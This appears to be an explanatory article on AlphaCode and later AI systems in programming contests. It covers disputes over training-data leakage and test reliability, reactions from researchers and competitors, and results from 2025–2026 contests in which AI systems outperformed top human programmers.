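*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, an outside study by Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022), compared 44 of AlphaCode's correct programs with 31,736 human submissions to the same 22 problems. It measured similarity by shared runs of three consecutive tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, each program's closest human match scored 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four programs were identical to a human one, all on problems rated 800. The researchers concluded that AlphaCode's code was a mixture of many people's code.

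The data do not fully support that conclusion. The human programs were written for problems published after AlphaCode's training data ended, so AlphaCode could not have copied them. Very easy problems have short solutions, and people who solve them independently often write nearly the same thing. The study did not measure how closely human submissions resemble one another, so it cannot show that AlphaCode's code is unusually derivative.

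### The dispute over problem 1810G

AlphaCode 2 is harder to check because Gemini Pro's training data is secret and the technical report has no section on leakage. The argument centred on the 3200-rated problem, 1810G, which Google featured in its launch demonstration. It comes from CodeTON Round 4, held in spring 2023, the only combined-division contest in the set. Only 21 people solved it during the round. In the run that He examined, the system solved A, B, C and G but not D, E or F, and it needed seven attempts at B.

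Competitors found this pattern odd and compared the system's accepted programs with the editorial. The main loops had the same structure and some variable names matched, while six programs by leading contestants were organised quite differently. One commenter considered leakage "practically confirmed", and another put the chance at about 80%.

Rémi Leblond, who led the project, replied that the models had never seen the problem, its solutions or its editorial. He said the fine-tuning data ended well before the contest, searches of the pre-training data had found no trace of the problem, and the model did not reproduce the problem or its editorial when tested. The pre-trained model could not solve the problem until it had undergone a good deal of fine-tuning. Even then, the share of correct samples was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems from the training set. The team added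 that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly 100% of the problems it had trained on.

Leblond also said the submissions were nearly identical because the team had been debugging in public and all of those programs came from one cluster. He suspected that the system solved the problem on its first submission because the example test was unusually thorough, so few wrong programs could pass it.

The resemblance to the editorial is weak evidence because there are not many ways to write the solution once the key relation is known. The problem concerns a random sequence of +1s and −1s and asks for an expected score that depends on the highest running total. If *aᵢ* is the term at position *i*, and *Mᵢ* is the highest total counting from that position onwards, and never less than zero, then *Mᵢ* = max(0, *aᵢ* + *Mᵢ*₊₁). This relation is hard to find, but after finding it a solver needs little more than two nested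 loops and one line of arithmetic.

The low success rate is Google DeepMind's best argument against memorisation, because a model should produce a memorised answer often. But nobody outside the company could check that rate. Leblond said he could reveal little about the pre-training data, and a search for exact text can miss a paraphrased or translated explanation. On balance, wholesale memorisation looks unlikely, because a model that had memorised the editorials for these contests should have solved far more than a handful of problems rated above 1600. This one problem may still have leaked into the training data.

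Removing 1810G would reduce the number of solved problems only from about 33 to 32 out of 77. The effect on the percentile could be larger, because a very hard problem is worth many points and the method averages scores.

Several competitors proposed settling the matter by entering AlphaCode 2 in enough live rated contests to give it a stable rating. The model could not have trained on those problems because they would not have been published yet. Chilli also asked for a live evaluation, but accepted that the team was probably not free to provide one. Google DeepMind did not publish a live evaluation.

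### How reliable the dataset's tests were

The ranks are at least based on the official judge's full set of tests, unlike the solve rates on DeepMind's own dataset, CodeContests, such as AlphaCode's 34.2%. Codeforces doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the dataset lacked many of the large inputs that expose slow programs. To compensate, Li and colleagues altered existing inputs at random and kept a new one if 30 correct solutions agreed on the output. This reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%, but the share that were wrong or too slow fell only from 88% to 46%.

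The effect is clearest on the hardest problems. With 100,000 samples, the 41B model appeared to solve 31.6% of the validation problems rated 3200 or more, but only 7.8% of those rated 2400 to 2700. On the test set it solved none of the problems in the top band. The team attributed the high validation figure to slow programs that the tests had let through and to the small sample, since only eight validation problems were in the top band. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues, working outside DeepMind, also found slow programs. When they ran AlphaCode's supposedly correct programs on inputs of the maximum size, 8 of 22 in C++ and 5 of 22 in Python took longer than five seconds.

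The dataset also rejects some correct programs, because about a quarter of the validation problems allow more than one correct output and the dataset checks for only one.

Later audits found more faults, mostly in the training problems, which make up nearly all of the dataset. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check whether each generated input obeyed the rules of its problem, and only 67.1% did. It also ran 1.72 million submissions, already labelled correct or incorrect, on the tests for 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of those problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct solutions, because inputs were invalid and the tests did not support alternative answers.

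Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, reported better results for the original tests, which accepted 85.18% of correct solutions and rejected 81.52% of incorrect ones. The two audits are hard to reconcile. If the tests for 4,000 of 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of correct solutions, the average acceptance rate across problems can't exceed about 65%. Cai and colleagues had first removed solutions that failed the example tests, which may explain part of the difference. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, examined 2,000 problems and found 71.41% of the tests valid. After they removed the invalid tests, the rest caught 76 to 78% of incorrect programs.

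In these audits, the tests accepted roughly a fifth of incorrect programs. That figure isn't directly comparable with DeepMind's 4%, which is the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The validation problems also had more generated tests, an average of 190 each compared with 79 for the training problems. The audits are therefore a stronger warning to researchers who train models on CodeContests than a correction to AlphaCode's 34.2%. The slow programs are a bigger problem for that figure.

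## How researchers and competitors judged the results, and what later systems showed

Many critics of AlphaCode's method also admired what it could do. They disagreed mostly about the standard of comparison, because AlphaCode looked astonishing compared with earlier AI but ordinary compared with a good competitor.

### Computer scientists' first reactions

Aaronson worked through the paper's example problems himself. He listed the usual objections, including AlphaCode's million candidate programs and the two thirds of problems it failed, and then told readers to forget them. He wrote that, compared with AI in his student days 20 to 25 years earlier, it was as if a dog had begun to hold conversations in English and people were complaining about its grammar. He felt fairly confident that programming would now look different, though he saw no obvious path from solving contest problems to AI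 taking over the world.

His example was a problem that presents a system of linear equations as a story about singers. With four singers, the first equation has the coefficients 1, 2, 3, 4, the second has 4, 1, 2, 3, and each later one shifts them another place. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of singers, but the pattern allows a faster one. The coefficients of each unknown add up to 10 over the four equations, so adding all the equations and dividing by 10 gives the sum of the unknowns, *S*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *S* − 4*x*₁, and therefore *x*₁, and subtracting the other neighbouring pairs in the same way gives the other unknowns. AlphaCode found a solution whose running time is proportional to the number of singers.

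In the comments, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested changing the analogy to a dog that spoke in eloquent paragraphs, with fewer slips than most people, but was barely better than existing dogs at reasoning over longer stretches.

Davis called AlphaCode astonishing too. He found its programs intricate, clever and quite indirectly related to the problem statements. But he warned against treating it as an average human programmer, partly because it depended on mass sampling and example tests. He also pointed out that people had written the code that filtered and selected the programs. He didn't hold this against AlphaCode, but thought it mattered when people cited the system as evidence that machine learning alone is enough for AI.

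In a commentary in *Science*, quoted by GeekWire, J. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that AlphaCode had no explicit built-in knowledge of the structure of computer code and had learned it from existing programs. He thought it might seem surprising that this approach ever produced correct code, and invited researchers who preferred to combine learning with engineered knowledge to do better. Kolter and Davis were describing different parts of the system, a model that had learned from data to write programs and a selection procedure that people had designed. Nobody yet knew whether a stronger model would still need that procedure.

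Matthew Hutson collected more reactions for a *Science* news story, which Portside reprinted as *AI Learns To Write Computer Code in 'Stunning' Advance*. Kevin Ellis of Cornell University considered clustering the most innovative step and was surprised by the programs' originality. The "stunning" in the headline came from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the paper on Codex, which AlphaCode had outperformed. Armando Solar-Lezama of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was also impressed but noted that real programming often means managing large bodies of code in several places, which takes a more holistic understanding of the software.

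### What competitors expected

DeepMind published endorsements from two people in competitive programming. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require an entrant to invent an algorithm, which he considered the hardest part. The results exceeded his expectations, and he put AlphaCode at the level of "a promising new competitor". Petr Mitrichev, a world-class competitor who worked at Google, was very impressed that it had made progress at all. DeepMind chose both quotations, and Mitrichev worked for its sister company, so they are weak evidence of what competitors in general thought.

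Opinions varied more in a Codeforces thread that a user called Una_Shem started in February 2022. Una_Shem raised the prospect of a match between an AI and Gennady Korotkevich, known as "tourist", one of the most successful competitive programmers ever. The first reply, with 871 votes, dismissed the AI as a "noob". One commenter was certain that AI would not beat tourist in Codeforces contests, "at least not in our century", arguing that it only simulates a mind and doesn't really learn. Another, whose comment was more popular, doubted that AI would consistently solve much harder problems within about 20 years, but thought it might sooner solve a few hard ones that were difficult because they required a lot of code.

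A former Go player disagreed. This commenter had given up on turning professional after DeepMind's AlphaGo appeared, and recalled that no good player had given AlphaGo any chance against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaCode's programs already used techniques such as binary search, and the commenter saw no strong barrier to harder techniques, although AI did not yet seem able to invent algorithms.

Others in the thread discussed how to get better training data. A Go program can generate as many training games as needed by playing itself, but one commenter knew of no good equivalent for contest problems. Another suggested giving the model access to the programs that generate Codeforces tests and using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI and others later used a similar approach.

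Some competitors were no more impressed by AlphaCode 2 in December 2023 than by the original. One expected such models to perform much better within a decade but thought AlphaCode 2 had achieved a higher rating without any real improvement in the method. Another hoped that the first system to surpass people would not do it by sampling millions of programs.

### The argument about the pace of AI

People who forecast advanced AI used AlphaCode as evidence in an older dispute. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected progress to come through a long series of improvements, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, thought a few insights could produce sudden jumps. In a 2022 online discussion, one participant thought AlphaCode supported Christiano because its gains came from many small changes to training and selection, but hadn't expected such changes to achieve so much so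 soon. Another asked whether the result also suggested faster progress, which would support Yudkowsky. AlphaCode can't settle the dispute, because many small changes can also add up to rapid progress.

The first participant moved their forecast forward by only a few months to a year, because the solve rate rose slowly with more samples. AlphaCode's published figures support this reasoning. Between a thousand and a million samples, each tenfold increase added about 4.4 percentage points to the solve rate. At that rate, AlphaCode would have needed about 10²¹ samples per problem to solve the whole validation set. But developers did more than draw extra samples from the same kind of model, so the calculation doesn't work as a forecast for AI.

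### Reasoning models and hand-designed selection

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning model" trained with reinforcement learning that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Within a single sample, it can run its code, find errors and try another approach, which AlphaCode could not do.

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI then tested whether such a model still needed a selection procedure like AlphaCode's. It built a contest system, o1-ioi, by training o1 further on programming problems and adding clustering and a learned scoring function. It compared o1 and o1-ioi with an early version of their successor, o3, which had no hand-designed procedure for the Codeforces test. That test simulated contests from Division 1, the stronger group, that were held after the models' training data ended.

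| System | Selection designed by people | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | none | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | none | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi | reject programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi | full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | none | 2724 | 99.8th |

Selection added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, and most of that gain came from the simple filter. The move to o3 added another 510 points and made the procedure unnecessary.

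The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for secondary-school students, gave a similar result. It has six problems worth 100 points each, awards partial credit for subtasks and allows 50 submissions per problem. At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi competed live and scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, so it had written enough good programs for a gold medal but, like AlphaCode, it couldn't pick out its best ones.

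OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. The team sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, simpler but slower program and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI reported that this strategy emerged from training and that nobody had designed it.

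Davis's objection about example tests therefore applies much less to o3, which can create its own tests. His point about hand-written selection is also weaker, but the experiment doesn't show that selection had become useless, because OpenAI trained o3 more heavily than o1-ioi and did not report how o3 would have done with the full procedure.

Researchers at Nvidia got strong results with AlphaCode's approach. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used mass generation and clustering to reach gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with a model that anyone can download. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, built by members of the same group, that also learns from its failures during the contest. For the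 2026 IOI, the model wrote 200 programs per problem in each of four rounds, and the system submitted ten dissimilar ones each time. The system gave the model earlier programs and their scores before it wrote the next batch. In a fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the system ran them on 100 generated inputs to choose the last ten.

The newer system generated 1,800 programs per problem, compared with AlphaCode's million, but it reasoned at length before writing each one. A version of the model averaged about 84,000 tokens per attempt on the previous year's problems. At that rate, 1,800 attempts would take about 150 million tokens. If an AlphaCode program had about 200 tokens, a million of them would total 200 million. On this rough estimate, the two systems generated a similar amount of text per problem.

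### Results against the best human competitors

Google entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the ICPC World Finals in September 2025. Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved 10 of the 12 problems within the five-hour limit, eight of them in the first 45 minutes. It would have placed second among 139 university teams. It competed remotely under ICPC rules and started ten minutes after the teams. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran tests and improved their programs using one another's attempts. The ICPC confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

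One of the ten was Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to set a network of ducts, each open, closed or partly open, to fill every reservoir as quickly as possible. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value, computed the best duct settings for any given set of values, and then searched for the values that constrained the flow most. Mirzayanov had considered this kind of invention the hardest part of a contest.

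OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025).

People stayed ahead of AI a little longer in heuristic contests, where entrants spend hours improving an imperfect answer to one open-ended problem. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model by about 9.5% in the 2025 heuristic final of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI later won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people.

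In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour people. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) nevertheless reports Psyho's guess that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the algorithm division, which is closer to the contests AlphaCode attempted, the system solved all five problems in seven hours. The 12 human finalists, all among the best in the world, left two of the five unsolved.

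OpenAI, which sponsored the event, ran the system without internet access. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said the system could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. It solved Problem D after about three hours and several failed attempts, whereas AlphaCode gained little from extra time.

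Nvidia's system took the 2026 IOI problems in August, during the contest and before the problems were made public, and scored 535.4 out of 600. The winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the same score for Xu. The contest's organisers did not supervise Nvidia's run, and it doesn't count in the official rankings. In five more runs after the contest, without the enlarged last round, the system averaged 521.72, and its lowest score, 495.0, was just below Xu's.

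| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI, 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 points | 498.27 points |

By the summer of 2026, the best systems were ahead of the best people in these contests, and by a wide margin at AtCoder. The systems competed under the same rules as people but with different resources. Nvidia used up to 760 high-end chips, for instance, while the three members of an ICPC team share one computer. The contests were live and used new problems, which removes most of the doubt about leaked solutions that surrounded AlphaCode 2.

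The forecast that AI would need about 20 years to consistently solve much harder problems proved wrong within three, when o3 reached a rating of 2724. The prediction about tourist is harder to judge because it concerned one person on Codeforces. The runner-up in the AtCoder algorithm final, "tour1st", is not Korotkevich, and AtCoder (2026) lists this finalist as representing China. But the commenter's reason for the prediction, that AI could not cope with unfamiliar problems, has proved wrong, since AI solved two problems in a contest that none of the finalists could solve. The former Go player's warning was much closer to what happened.

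### Contest skill and ordinary software work

Even after these victories, critics can still object that contests test only a small part of a programmer's job. In the comments on Aaronson's post, a developer wrote that the usual struggle was finding out which problem the customer actually wanted solved. Aaronson agreed that this was a huge part of the work and likely to be harder for AI. Shore expected people to remain necessary for that reason, even if AlphaCode's successors could program. He compared giving an AI a precise request to writing source code, which already specifies exactly what a compiler should produce.

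Sam Skjonsberg, an engineer at the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that the contest results did not show whether people could read AlphaCode's code. He found that ChatGPT's programs often had small bugs but were readable and easy to change.

OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, to test whether its models' progress extended beyond contests. Models had five tries at writing a fix for each issue, and their scores rose along with their contest ratings.

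| Change of model | Gain in Codeforces rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 450 | 8.1 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | 415 | 8.6 points |
| o1 to o3 | 1,051 | 22.8 points |

Each percentage point on the software test corresponded to roughly 50 rating points. The relation was looser on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects with no public tests. The first change of model raised the share of projects solved at the first attempt by about 10 percentage points. The second raised it by only 3, to 63.92%, although it raised the contest rating almost as much as the first had.

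This is decent evidence that OpenAI's models improved at contest problems and software work together. It doesn't show that practice on contest problems caused the improvement in software work, because the later models also had more training of other kinds. It also gives no reason to expect the same pattern in a contest-only system like AlphaCode.

SWE-bench Verified also leaves out much of what Shore and the developer were talking about, because its makers had people check the tasks and remove those with unclear descriptions. They did this so that a model's score would reflect its ability to fix the software, but a working programmer who gets an unclear request has to find out what the customer meant.
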